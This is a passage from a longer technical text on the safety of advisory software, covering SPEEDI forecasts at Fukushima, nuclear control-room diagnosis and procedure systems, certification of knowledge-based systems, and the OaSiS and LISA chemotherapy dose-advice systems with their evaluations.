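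Japan's parliamentary commission judged the SPEEDI forecasts to be of limited use for evacuation decisions and wanted better emergency monitoring instead, as Chino reports in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. The science ministry's own inquiry argued that nobody could know how accurate the forecasts were without information on the state of the reactors, according to The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012).

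Part of this can be checked against data that the prefecture later recovered from its monitoring posts. Chino compared these data with the forecasts and found that SPEEDI had reproduced the main movements of the plume on 12, 15 and 16 March, with timing errors of up to about three hours. It did badly on the nearly calm mornings of 12 and 13 March, when small increases in radiation appeared in several directions at once. Chino worked for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor had developed SPEEDI, but the comparison uses published measurements.

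Even an accurate wind forecast does not settle the dispute, because someone also has to guess when the release will happen. Early in the afternoon of 12 March, the maps showed the plume moving south, which could have led officials to send people north. But the wind had turned by the time a reactor building exploded at 15:36, and by 17:00 the dose rate at a post 3.9 km to the north-northwest had reached 904 microsieverts per hour. New hourly maps tracked the change, but evacuees on crowded roads could hardly have received them, when most town governments had learned even of the evacuation orders from television and other media.

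The maps would not have kept Takahashi out of Tsushima either. When he set out on the morning of 12 March, they showed the plume going out to sea and covered only the next two hours.

The case for using the forecasts is much stronger on 15 March. At 02:32 the local emergency centre received a 24-hour forecast of higher doses south of the plant from dawn and northwest of it in the evening. At 06:51 the agency's centre in Tokyo received another, showing iodine settling on the ground to the northwest. The dose rate at the plant's main gate reached 11,930 microsieverts per hour at 09:00, which gave officials good evidence that a release was under way. They did not know its size, but they could have advised Namie to leave before midday or stay indoors until the plume had passed. Chino thinks there was enough time for such a precaution.

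It is hard to say how much radiation such advice would have spared people. The estimates of 23 March put infant thyroid doses above the 100-millisievert criterion in some areas outside the evacuation zone. The government's advisers pointed out that these figures assumed a child stayed outdoors 24 hours a day, and recommended taking measurements before changing the zones. Teams examined children in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate in the last week of March, and none exceeded the screening level. This suggests that the estimates were too high for those children, but the tests did not cover Namie.

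### Plant conditions and measurements instead

Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, issued emergency guidelines in 2012. *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1* describes them as a response to earlier failings such as the neglect of residents' point of view. In October 2014 the Authority decided not to use SPEEDI's forecasts for protective actions at all. It reasoned that nobody can reliably predict when a release will start or how large it will be, and later argued that acting on such a forecast could increase people's exposure.

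Under the guidelines, people within about 5 km leave when the plant reaches a defined state, such as the loss of all means of cooling a reactor, without waiting for a release. People between about 5 and 30 km go indoors. After a release, people evacuate within hours if the measured dose rate reaches 500 microsieverts per hour, and relocate temporarily within about a week if it reaches 20. These are simple stored rules, so the new scheme is closer to a knowledge-based system than SPEEDI was.

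The reading of 330 in Namie would have led to relocation within about a week but not to immediate evacuation. However, residents had been breathing the plume for hours before anyone took the reading, and a rule that depends on measured contamination cannot prevent that exposure. The guidelines rely on sheltering to reduce the dose in the meantime.

The national association of governors and Niigata Prefecture, which hosts the country's largest nuclear plant, objected because they wanted to use forecasts to act before the plume arrived. In March 2016 the cabinet ministers responsible for nuclear policy let local governments use forecasts on their own responsibility, although the Authority, the national regulator, still considered the forecasts harmful.

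The Noto earthquake of January 2024 also exposed weaknesses in the Authority's approach. It wrecked houses in which people would have had to shelter, blocked roads, and cut off data from as many as 18 monitoring posts around the Shika nuclear plant. After a review, the Authority set out in 2025 that the government should decide at three days whether sheltering can continue. The review did not restore forecasts to the national rules, which in early 2026 still relied on plant conditions and measurements.

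### Advice without its main input

A data link that fails for nine hours a year is available 99.9% of the time. If the earthquake that damages the reactor also cuts the link, its availability during accidents may be close to zero. As in breast screening, an average is misleading when failures are concentrated in the hardest cases. An approver should ask how likely each input is to survive the accident the advice is meant for.

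Better batteries and cables reduce this problem but do not remove it, so someone has to decide in advance what the output can be used for when an input is missing. The Investigation Committee found that many of the responsible officials believed SPEEDI had no role in evacuation once the release data were unavailable. Japan's monitoring guidelines provided for runs without those data, but the agencies had never agreed whether the results could guide an evacuation. They also had not decided who should operate the program and publish its maps if the local emergency centre failed.

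Chino's proposals for future use suggest what such an agreement might contain.

| Information available | Reasonable use of the map | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and terrain only | Sending out monitoring cars, and identifying places downwind over the next few hours | Whether any place will reach an intervention level |
| Weather, terrain and some measurements | Estimating the size of the release and rough doses elsewhere | Later releases |
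| Weather, terrain and a release estimate | Comparing projected doses with intervention levels | How far the estimate is wrong |

The last row also needs evidence. Chino points out that nobody had verified whether SPEEDI would have given reliable doses even with the release data it was designed to receive. A safety case written before 2011 would have had to address this. The 2008 drill could not provide that evidence, because a drill tests whether people follow the procedure, not whether the predicted doses are right.

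Officials also need to see which parts of a forecast are uncertain. European researchers working on RODOS have run the simulation many times with different weather forecasts and releases, so they can map how often the dose in each place exceeds an intervention level. If the plume passes over one town in 35 of 50 runs and over another in 15, an official can see that the second town is a poor destination for evacuees from the first, even though it would look safe on a single map based on the most likely wind.

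The message that accompanied the agency's maps on 12 March called the predictions unreliable because they were based on an assumed release. This was a good reason to distrust the predicted doses. But the predicted directions depended mainly on the wind forecast, so the recipients needed a separate judgment of how reliable the directions were.

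## Fault diagnosis and procedure advice in nuclear control rooms

The crew of a nuclear plant cannot see into the reactor and has to judge its condition from instruments. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A lamp on the control panel showed only whether the valve had an electrical signal to open, and when it went out, the operators wrongly concluded that the valve was shut. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but a misleading water level convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

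The operators had plenty of data but misunderstood the plant's condition. Over the next two decades, engineers wrote software to help operators interpret such data, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a specialists' meeting about it in Manchester in 1996. The IAEA's report of the meeting, *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), warns that operators may have too little to do while a plant runs well and too much information when something unexpected happens. The table lists the main kinds of support and one way each could mislead operators.

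| Support | What the software does | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm reduction | Hides or groups alarms that follow from another alarm | A hidden alarm has a separate cause |
| Fault diagnosis | Matches readings to stored rules and names likely causes | The real cause is not in the rules, or a sensor is wrong |
| Computerised procedures | Displays each instruction with the readings it needs | The crew is following the wrong procedure |
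| Safety function monitoring | Compares key readings with limits, whatever the cause | The accident has damaged the instruments |

### From readings to a ranked list of causes

In a paper in the IAEA report, Fandrich and Metzner of Siemens describe DIWA, a rule-based system that diagnoses faults in a plant's water chemistry. One of its rules detects a leak in the condenser, where steam from the turbine turns back into water. Cooling water from a river or the sea runs through tubes in the condenser. If a tube leaks, salts enter the plant's very pure water and make it conduct electricity better.

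DIWA first converts each reading into symptoms such as "high" or "rising", each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The rule concludes that the condenser is leaking if conductivity is rising in the steam generator, high or rising in the condensate, constant in the make-up water (fresh water that replaces losses), and high or rising in the feed water. The program takes the lowest value where the rule has "and", and the highest where it has "or". These readings are invented:

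| Where conductivity is measured | Confidence in each symptom | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Steam generator | Rising 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Condensate | High 0.4, rising 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Make-up water | Constant 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Feed water | High 0.3, rising 0.7 | 0.7 |

The lowest of the four is 0.7, so the program reports a condenser leak with a confidence of 0.7. Suppose another rule points to contaminated make-up water if conductivity is rising in both the make-up water and the steam generator. If the confidence that conductivity is rising in the make-up water is only 0.05, the program gives this cause a confidence of 0.05 and ranks it second.

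Siemens found that "and", "or" and "not" could not express everything its experts knew. Some symptoms make a diagnosis more likely when present but mean nothing when absent. The designers added an operator for these, which raises a diagnosis of confidence *a* when a supporting symptom has confidence *b*:

new confidence = the smaller of 1 and *a* × (1 + *b*/2)

A supporting symptom with a score of 0.6 would raise the score for a condenser leak from 0.7 to 0.91. The operator can then open a description of the fault with recommended actions, and use a diagram to trace the result back through the rules.

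The confidence values of 0.7 and 0.91 show how well the readings fit a rule. They are not probabilities, so diagnoses with a confidence of 0.7 are not necessarily correct 70% of the time. To find out how often they are correct, someone would have to compare many of them with what engineers later found in the plant.

A faulty sensor can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the make-up water is contaminated, but its sensor has stuck at the old value. The other three conductivities could rise as before, so the program would still rank the condenser leak first and the true cause last. DIWA checks its readings against limits, recent trends and one another, but a steady, normal-looking value might pass these checks.

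With water chemistry, there is usually time to find such a mistake. DIWA is meant to detect slow changes well before they would shut the plant down, and a chemist can test a sample of the make-up water in the laboratory. In a fast accident, the crew may have to act on the same kind of advice within minutes.

### Protecting safety functions without a diagnosis

One way to depend less on the diagnosis is to check whether the plant is still doing the few things that keep the core safe. In another paper in the IAEA report, Humble and Welbourne of the British engineering company NNC describe Interact, a demonstration of on-screen emergency procedures based on displays and instructions for the Sizewell B reactor in England. Interact covers six critical safety functions, in order of priority: keeping the nuclear reaction shut down, cooling the core, removing heat from the plant, keeping the reactor's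 pressure boundary intact, protecting the containment building, and maintaining the amount of coolant.

The threat to each function can be off-normal, severe or extreme. A severe or extreme threat requires action unless a function higher on the list is also under severe or extreme threat. Suppose the reactor has tripped (control rods have dropped in to stop the nuclear reaction), but it is still producing too many neutrons and the heat-removal readings are slightly outside their normal range. If the neutron reading counts as a severe threat, the crew deals with that first.

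Interact then displays possible remedies, which its designers call success paths. The one they built as a demonstration pumps boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the coolant. The right half of the screen gives an instruction and the left half shows the few readings needed to carry it out. The operator selects the pumps, presses "enable" and then "operate", and checks whether the pumps have started. If they have not, the operator can repeat the command. The crew can follow these steps without knowing why the reaction has not stopped.

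Humble and Welbourne had the operator, rather than the software, decide how severe a threat was, because an accident could have destroyed the instruments. They provided alternative readings for each decision. They also wanted two people to approach the problem differently. The reactor operator follows the procedure for a particular type of accident, while the supervisor or an assistant checks the safety functions. This makes it less likely that a wrong first idea will mislead the whole crew.

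While turning the written instructions into screens, the designers found ambiguous steps and operations with no instruction for what to do if they failed, and they reported most of these problems to the procedure writers. The designers ran out of time to try the concept with operators, so Interact shows that such a system is feasible but gives little evidence of how well a crew would use it.

### Experiments with operators

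In *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, Converse (1995) tested computerised procedures with licensed reactor operators. Eight teams of two learned to run a scaled-down plant and used both paper and computerised procedures. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which sponsored the study, teams in normal operation took as long to start and complete a procedure with the computer as with paper, and made as many errors. The mental effort they reported did not differ consistently between the two.

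Eight teams are too few to rule out a modest difference. Crews also need the least help during normal operation, so this result is weak evidence about emergencies.

Another NRC study looked at emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover. Up to 11 crews from each of two plants faced variants of two accidents on training simulators, and the researchers analysed 38 cases from video recordings. In one accident, reactor coolant leaked into a connected system not built for such high pressure. In the other, the plant lost its means of removing heat from the reactor. In a number of cases, crews dealt with problems that were not in the procedures by working out for themselves what was happening and planning a response.

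Putting the same procedures on a screen would not have filled those gaps. A diagnostic system might help a crew think of more causes, but it might also interrupt the reasoning that helped these crews cope, especially if it displayed a single answer with high confidence. The study was not designed to test this.

Comparing paper procedures with on-screen support measures how much the support helps, but does not show what crews do when its advice is wrong. That would require an experiment in which the computer sometimes gives a plausible but false diagnosis. Researchers could record how many crews follow it, how long the others take to reject it, and whether crews in either group stop a pump they should have left running. They would also need crews with no computer advice, because operators can misdiagnose an accident unaided, as they did at Three Mile Island.

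### Evidence for accidents that have not happened

If a diagnostic system correctly identified 299 accidents in a row, and these were a fair sample of all accidents, a statistician could claim with 95% confidence that the system misdiagnoses fewer than 1% of accidents. Only a few power reactors have suffered a meltdown, so nobody can collect this evidence from real severe accidents.

Simulators can provide hundreds of runs, but only of accidents that somebody has thought to program. In an invented example, 90 of 100 accidents are of foreseen types and 10 are not. A system that misdiagnoses 2% of the foreseen accidents and 70% of the others makes about nine mistakes, seven of them in the unforeseen group. A simulator test using only foreseen accidents would give an error rate of 2%.

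Crews most need advice in those ten accidents, because they already have training and a written procedure for the other 90. But according to the IAEA report, extreme accidents call for human flexibility and judgement, and they are so unusual that a computer solution is very difficult or impossible to specify.

Checking the knowledge base directly is more practical. *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, by the American contractor SAIC, reports a three-day experiment in which 20 people from nuclear utilities, the NRC's training centre and other organisations looked for defects in two real nuclear expert systems. One system tracked emergency procedures and the other assessed plant safety. Half the participants worked by hand and half received results from automated checking tools. Those given the tools' results found more defects of every type, raised fewer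 false alarms and finished sooner.

The most effective tool was simulated and used additional engineering information about the systems. Its results suggest what a good checker could achieve, but are weaker evidence for the tools that already existed. The participants also had a knowledge base and a set of requirements to compare, and such a comparison will not reveal an accident that is missing from both.

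The IAEA report recommends that developers trace every item in the knowledge base to a design document or a named expert, and record the advice displayed so that investigators can study it after an incident. Developers can test the finished system by feeding it real or simulated plant states, but must also show that any simulation is correct. The specialists accepted that such testing may never be complete.

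### When advice undermines automatic protection

Because the evidence will be incomplete, designers usually keep the advice separate from the systems that shut the reactor down and start emergency cooling. The advisory computer can read plant data but cannot send commands, so the automatic protection still works if the computer crashes or gives a wrong diagnosis. The IAEA report took a similar position. It advised against letting knowledge-based systems control safety-related equipment directly and predicted that it would be some time before anyone could justify them in safety-critical roles.

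Separating the diagnostic computer from the protection system stops the computer from interfering with it, but the operators still can. During the leak at Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started as designed and the crew then reduced their flow. The crew had no diagnostic computer, but one that mistook a leak for excess water could lead operators to do the same.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the automatic system fails in 10 out of 10,000 accidents that need emergency cooling. In another 20, the computer wrongly recommends reducing the flow, and operators follow this advice in 6 of these. Cooling is then lost in 16 accidents, 60% more than an analysis of the automatic equipment alone would predict.

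The plant could still be safer with the computer. Suppose that without it, crews would mistakenly reduce the flow in 15 accidents, for a total of 25 failures including the 10 automatic ones. If good advice prevents 10 of those 15 mistakes and bad advice causes 6 new ones, the total with the computer is 10 + 5 + 6, or 21. The safety case therefore needs to estimate both the mistakes that the advice prevents and those it causes. The IAEA report lists questions that a regulator is likely to ask, including whether the operator has any other source of information and what would happen if the operator acted on bad advice.

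Wrong advice can also cause harm by delaying action. Some protective steps are manual, and a crew that spends ten minutes on the wrong procedure may start them too late. Keeping the automatic protection independent does not prevent this delay.

A stronger defence is to forbid the crew to stop a protective system based on a diagnosis alone. They would first have to confirm from separate measurements that the core no longer needed it. At Three Mile Island, the temperature and pressure together would have shown that the coolant was boiling. Safety function monitoring can provide this check only if it does not depend on the sensor that misled the diagnostic program.

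On-screen control makes the check more important. Interact puts the instruction and the button that carries it out on the same display, which saves time when the instruction is right. The separate "enable" and "operate" buttons protect against an accidental click but not against a wrong instruction, because an operator who believes the instruction will press both.

### Safe-KBS and certification

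In the late 1990s, a European project called Safe-KBS tried to work out how an independent body could certify knowledge-based software for safety-critical use. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists three applications: nuclear energy production, sea transport and a decision aid for aircrew. The aircraft electronics company Sextant Avionique led the project, and the Norwegian certification body Det Norske Veritas was responsible for safety and certification. The partners planned to rebuild parts of the aircrew and nuclear systems and put both through a simulated certification.

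O'Hara, Shadbolt and Tennison (2000) explain in *Certifying KBSs* that knowledge-based systems might need different treatment from conventional software because they often use rules of thumb, which make their output harder to predict. After a detailed case study, they nevertheless concluded that CommonKADS, an established method for building such systems, needed very little adjustment to support certification.

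Safe-KBS built partly on the same method. *Validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* (Coenen, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2000) reports on the results of Safe-KBS, which included a development process with support for certification and a catalogue of designs meant to increase confidence in the finished system. The certification scheme grouped checks into classes so that different certifiers would reach the same result, and gave each piece of software a profile so that one certifier could repeat an assessment and get the same answer.

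This kind of consistency is valuable to manufacturers, who do not want approval to depend on the inspector. But two certifiers can apply the same checks to the same rules and both miss that the rules omit a possible accident.

Researchers also wanted to know whether ordinary software checks worked on knowledge bases. Coenen and colleagues describe an experiment that planted faults in a sample system and then used conventional methods to look for them. Finding planted faults is weaker evidence that the methods would find kinds of fault nobody thought to plant, as with the known wiring problems used to test AutoSteve. Formal methods use mathematics to specify and check software. Dondossola, of the Italian company ENEL, concluded that no single formal method suited every knowledge-based system.

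### The British regulator and AI

Learned models make it harder to deal with both missing accidents and unpredictable outputs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, commissioned the consultancy Adelard to examine how AI fits its existing rules. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) found the regulator's safety principles strong but said the guidance for applying them needed interpretation and extra reasoning.

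In 2023, ONR funded research on trying out AI in a regulatory sandbox, for which Adelard wrote example safety cases. In 2024, ONR published a white paper on its approach to AI, and another with the Canadian and American nuclear regulators on what developers should consider.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026), also written for ONR, covers uses from maintenance to advice for operators during a fault, including language models that summarise plant data in answer to an operator's questions. It finds that AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave, which makes their hazards hard to analyse.

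The report mostly considers models that stop learning before they enter service. If a model kept learning in service, its developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. Many of the proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where engineers may have a better chance than in live operation of checking the output before anyone relies on it.

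For AI in operation, Adelard recommends assessing the whole system, including the people, before analysing the hazards of the model itself. It also expects that operators may have to supervise the AI and recognise when it is going wrong. This would be hard in an emergency, because a crew already unsure which instruments to trust would also have to decide whether to trust the model.

Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work on safety at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, raise the same concern about oil and gas plants in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*. They criticise approaches to AI risk that rely too heavily on the human operator as the last barrier against an accident. They also point out that plants have plenty of data from normal operation but very little from accidents, so a learned model may do badly on the abnormal patterns that matter most.

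Ringstad and colleagues would instead assess AI as part of the safety barriers that a plant already has. An AI system that shuts equipment down would count as a technical barrier, whereas one that diagnoses a fault during a flood of alarms would affect how well operators carry out their safety tasks. Assessors can then include the AI in the same accident analysis as the pumps and the crew, and examine which barriers its mistakes could weaken. Ringstad and colleagues say that companies still need practical tools for this kind of assessment.

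## Chemotherapy dose advice built around a hazard analysis

Cancer drugs damage healthy tissue as well as tumours, and the gap between an effective dose and a life-threatening one is often narrow. Many suppress the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. A patient with too few white cells may die of an infection, and one with too few platelets may bleed to death. Too low a dose is also dangerous, because the cancer may come back.

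In the early 1990s, John Fox's group at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London tried to build reasoning about safety into software that advises on chemotherapy. The project, called RED, had two partners that were unusual for medical research, Lloyd's Register of Shipping and the law firm Masons. Lloyd's Register was interested in how to assess safety-critical software, and Masons was interested in who is liable when such software causes harm.

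In *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (1994), Fox, Hammond and colleagues explained that checking the software would not be enough. A program can work exactly as intended and still give unsafe advice, as with the outdated metformin threshold, because medical knowledge is incomplete and often uncertain. They called this the problem of consequential safety and proposed a second set of rules, about safety in general, that the program would apply to any treatment decision.

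### A general rule against making hazards worse

The group's prototype, OaSiS, was for doctors who treat cancer patients in clinical trials. Each trial has a detailed treatment plan called a protocol. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, 1994) reports that a clinic may use as many as 40 protocols of 30 to 50 pages each. OaSiS worked out a treatment from the protocol, then checked any changes the doctor made to that treatment against the safety rules.

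To find these rules, Hammond and colleagues analysed many protocols and talked to clinical and pharmacy staff. They found that instructions about quite different drugs often followed the same pattern. One pattern concerns an action A that would aggravate a hazard already created by another action, B. In plain logic, where ∧ means "and" and E is a side effect:

B is necessary ∧ B causes E ∧ E is hazardous ∧ A worsens E ∧ A has an alternative without E → do not do A during B

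Suppose a patient is receiving cisplatin, a cancer drug, and develops an infection. The doctor wants to add the antibiotic gentamicin.

| Condition | Fact in this case |
|---|---|
| B is necessary | The protocol requires cisplatin |
| B causes E | Cisplatin can damage the kidneys |
| E is hazardous | Kidney damage is potentially hazardous |
| A worsens E | Gentamicin can also damage the kidneys |
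| A has an alternative without E | Another antibiotic would treat the infection and spare the kidneys |

All five conditions hold, so the program rejects gentamicin and looks for a safer antibiotic.

The rule's main attraction is that it doesn't refer to any specific drug. If 10 cancer drugs and 30 other drugs can damage the kidneys, a list of forbidden pairs needs 300 entries, while the general rule needs only 40 facts about single drugs, plus their alternatives. The rule also covers pairs that nobody has thought about. Fox and Das made the wider case for this approach in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). A European project listed on CORDIS planned to add such rules to an established method for building knowledge-based systems, and they are described in its entry as a technique for dealing with unforeseeable hazards.

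"Unforeseeable" is too strong, because the rule can find an unforeseen combination of known side effects but not a side effect that is missing from the knowledge base. The rule's last condition sensibly allows gentamicin when no other antibiotic would work, since the doctor may then be right to give it. But the rule then gives no warning, even though this patient's kidneys are in more danger than those of a patient who can take another antibiotic.

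Other rules partly fill this gap. One recommends protective measures, such as giving fluids before chemotherapy so that vomiting does not dehydrate the patient. Another rejects actions that weaken a necessary treatment. Aspirin, for example, makes interferon alfa-2a less effective, whereas the painkiller indomethacin does not. Without such a rule, a program that checked only for side effects would tend to favour less chemotherapy, even for patients who need more.

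Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that their first version of the logic could not represent the order of events, permission or obligation. Doctors should avoid gentamicin immediately after cisplatin as well as during it, for example, but the logic could not express "after". The group experimented with a richer logic in which they could state that an action is safe, authorised or obligatory, or that it takes place between two times. This would allow a rule against gentamicin for a set number of days after cisplatin, although a doctor would still have to choose the number.

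Instructions that forbid a reason for an action, rather than the action itself, were harder still. For example, one protocol handbook tells doctors not to treat a high level of bilirubin, a substance that the liver clears from the blood, as a reason to reduce the dose of the drug etoposide. Hammond and colleagues did not yet know how best to handle such instructions.

### From blood count to dose in childhood leukaemia

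The group's later system, LISA (Leukaemia Intervention Scheduling and Advice), dealt with a much narrower decision. Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia is the most common childhood cancer. After intensive treatment, children take oral mercaptopurine every day and oral methotrexate once a week for two to three years to keep the disease from returning.

Cancer Research UK's *L.I.S.A. set to transform children's cancer care* (2003) explains that doctors and nurses choose the doses from the latest blood count and the counts and doses of the previous twelve weeks. A large regional centre shares each child's care with smaller local hospitals, and at the time they exchanged paper records by fax and telephone. LISA put the records on a website that all of them could use. It also proposed and explained that week's dose of each drug.

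LISA's developers wrote the dose rules of the British trial protocol in PROforma, a language for describing clinical guidelines. They treated dosing as moving between states. In such a scheme, a child might be on the full dose, a reduced dose or no drugs, and each new blood count determines whether the child changes state.

Mungle, Mahadevan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis toolkit for evaluation of drug titration practice in acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, give the rules of a later Indian protocol. Its thresholds may differ from LISA's, but it shows how such a decision works. The rules use the number of neutrophils, a type of white cell that fights infection, and of platelets, both in billions per litre of blood:

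- Stop both drugs if neutrophils are below 0.5 or platelets are below 50.
- Halve the doses if neutrophils are between 0.5 and 0.75 or platelets are between 50 and 75.
- Raise mercaptopurine by 10% if neutrophils have been at least 0.75 and platelets at least 75 for eight weeks in a row.
- Otherwise, continue with the same doses.

The next table applies these rules to an invented child who takes 50 mg of mercaptopurine a day and 20 mg of methotrexate a week.

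| Neutrophils | Platelets | Good weeks just before this one | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 180 | 3 | Continue |
| 1.1 | 180 | 7 | Raise mercaptopurine to 55 mg a day |
| 0.6 | 180 | 7 | Halve to 25 mg a day and 10 mg a week |
| 0.6 | 40 | 7 | Stop both drugs |

In the last row, the neutrophil count meets the condition for halving the dose and the platelet count meets the condition for stopping the drugs. A doctor would surely stop them, but a program needs an explicit order of priority. Writing a paper protocol as code exposes such conflicts, so a clinician can settle them before the program advises anyone.

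These rules are simple enough to test completely. If the child has a blood test every week, there are three ranges for neutrophils, three for platelets and eight runs of earlier good weeks (zero to six, and seven or more), which makes 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 situations. The correct advice is to stop in 40 of them, halve in 24, continue in 7 and increase in 1. Testers can try all 72, along with values exactly on each threshold, where a programmer may have written "at most 0.5" instead of "below 0.5". A real protocol needs more rules, such as when to restart treatment, but there are still far fewer situations than for accidents in a nuclear plant.

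### Turning hazards into obligations

Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, propose a way to decide how much safety work a medical advisory system needs. Developers begin with a brief HAZOP study of possible deviations, then place the system in one of four risk levels:

| Level | What could happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Following the advice could cause significant, avoidable harm |
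| 2 | The advice should not cause harm, but the system may overlook a problem that needs treatment |
| 3 | The system may fail to anticipate a later problem |
| 4 | Use or misuse has no identifiable effect on illness or death |

Chemotherapy advice clearly belongs in level 1. For the first three levels, developers carry out a full HAZOP and treat each hazard as an obligation the design must meet. They test whether the design meets each obligation and record the results in a safety case. Users should be able to read a summary of the safety case within the program.

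Applied to weekly leukaemia doses, the method might produce entries like these. They are illustrations, not LISA's own list.

| Deviation | Hazard | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The blood count belongs to another child | Full dose for a child with failing marrow | Check identity, and query a sudden change from the last count |
| The count is three weeks old | Advice ignores a recent fall | Give no advice without a recent count |
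| Another hospital's decision to stop treatment is missing | The program counts good weeks wrongly | Require a complete shared record |
| A threshold in the code is wrong | Every child near it may get the wrong dose | Test each threshold against the protocol |
| A parent gives the weekly drug daily | Severe methotrexate poisoning | State the day of the week on the prescription |
| The child has an infection that the program does not know about | Treatment continues when it should stop | Ask about symptoms, and let the doctor override |

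Only the fourth row concerns the accuracy of the rules. LISA's developers concluded in 2003 that relatively straightforward techniques could address safety in this case. That is plausible for the rules, because they are few and explicit. The problems in the other rows depend on laboratories, hospitals and families, so the developers could not deal with them by improving the program alone.

Fox and Thomson also suggest two safeguards for a system in use. It can record the patient data, advice and decisions for later investigation, and it can monitor the doctor's decisions and intervene if one appears inappropriate, much as OaSiS checks changes to a treatment plan.

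A program that held doctors strictly to the protocol could harm an unusual patient, such as a child Mungle and colleagues describe. The child's blood counts kept falling to dangerous levels, so the doctors had to stop treatment for 19 of 96 weeks. Half of their dose reductions and about a third of their decisions to stop were outside the protocol's rules. The child eventually tolerated only 15 mg of mercaptopurine a week, and doctors later found a genetic variant associated with poor tolerance of the drug.

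### Thirty-six clinicians and eight simulated cases

Bury, Hurt and colleagues (2004), in *A quantitative and qualitative evaluation of LISA, a decision support system*, describe an experiment with 36 clinicians who had varying experience of childhood leukaemia. Each chose doses for eight simulated cases, four with LISA and four with paper records and guidance. This gave 144 decisions for each method. The team published these results in 2005:

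| Result | With LISA | With paper |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous prescriptions | 0 | 54 |
| Deliberate departures from the protocol | 7 | 6 |
| Remaining decisions, consistent with the protocol | 137 | 84 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, which assumes that no decision belongs in both of the rows above it. LISA saved novices time but slowed experts down. All but one of the clinicians said they would be likely to use it.

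The 37.5% error rate with paper shows how hard the rules are to apply by hand. The difference between paper and LISA is far too large to be chance, and is good evidence that LISA helps clinicians follow the protocol. It is weaker evidence that LISA protects children, because an error in the experiment meant a departure from the same protocol that LISA applies. If LISA applies the protocol correctly, a clinician who accepts its advice cannot make an error by this standard.

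The true error rate could also be above zero. If the 144 decisions had been independent, finding no errors would rule out only rates above about 2%, with 95% confidence. A child on weekly dosing needs about 100 decisions in two years, so a 2% rate would mean about two wrong prescriptions per child. But the decisions were not independent, because the clinicians all worked on the same small set of cases. A mistake in a rule that none of those cases used would not have appeared.

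Bury and colleagues list no outcomes concerning what clinicians do when LISA is wrong. Clinicians made a similar number of deliberate departures with and without the system, which suggests that it did not simply make them obedient. But a clinician who departs from correct protocol advice because of a patient's circumstances may still fail to notice a dose based on the wrong blood count. As with reactor crews, only an experiment that included some wrong advice would show how often this happens.

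### A correct program with the wrong dose

A mathematical proof can go further than 144 decisions. With the Indian rules, a developer could prove that for every neutrophil count *n* and platelet count *p*:

if *n* < 0.5 or *p* < 50, the advice is "stop"

The proof covers all possible counts, including those that no tester tried. Automated checks can also find contradictory rules and combinations of counts that no rule covers. Fox and Thomson recommend such checks, but they point out that nobody can prove that a computer's medical knowledge is clinically complete or objectively correct. That knowledge can only represent current professional and scientific opinion.

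Specialists do not all agree on the rules for this treatment. *Clinical characteristics and risk factors of acute lymphoblastic leukemia in children* describes a Chinese protocol that aims for a total white cell count between 2 and 3, with neutrophils above 0.5 and platelets at 50 or more. If a child's counts fall below these levels, doctors stop the drugs for a week, check again, and restart at a 20% lower dose once the counts recover.

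For a child with a total white cell count of 2.4, neutrophils of 0.6 and platelets of 120, the Indian protocol halves the doses, while the Chinese protocol leaves them unchanged. One program could be proved to follow the Indian protocol and another the Chinese one, and they would give this child different advice. The protocols may suit different starting doses and patients, so the disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. But the proofs cannot show which protocol is better for the child. Even within one international trial, *Thiopurine Enhanced ALL Maintenance (TEAM)*, doctors may adjust doses by their national guidelines or by the trial's optional ones.

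A proof also assumes that the inputs are correct. If a laboratory attaches another child's neutrophil count of 1.2 to a child whose real count is 0.3, the program may recommend the full dose when it should recommend stopping, even though it has applied every rule correctly. Errors in coded records can have the same effect. Comparing each count with the previous one would catch some mix-ups, but *Prediction of leukocyte counts during paediatric acute lymphoblastic leukaemia maintenance therapy* notes that infections and other factors also make white cell counts fluctuate, so a strict check would flag many genuine results.

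Simulated cases also don't show whether better compliance with the protocol prevents relapses and deaths. Doctors may be more cautious with a real child than with a case on paper. In a group of 20 children, Mungle and colleagues found that prescribers departed from the rule for increasing doses 92% of the time. The group had only two episodes of dangerously low neutrophils, which suggests that many of the children could have tolerated higher doses. In another example, prescribers missed 17 opportunities to increase one child's dose.

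Too low a dose may harm a child as seriously as a sudden collapse in blood counts, though less visibly. *Survival Impact of Standardised ALL Maintenance Treatment Practice* (2024) compares outcomes for 210 children treated at the Tata Medical Center in Kolkata. Five years after starting maintenance treatment, 75% of those who received at least 80% of the protocol dose were alive without a relapse, compared with 60% of those who received less. Part of the difference may be because sicker children tolerate less of the drugs. Only a randomised trial could show how much of the difference dose advice would remove.

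This also raises a doubt about whether the four risk levels are right to place harmful advice above a failure to point out a problem. A program that never suggests a dose increase could contribute to a relapse without recommending anything that looks dangerous.

### Dose advice since LISA

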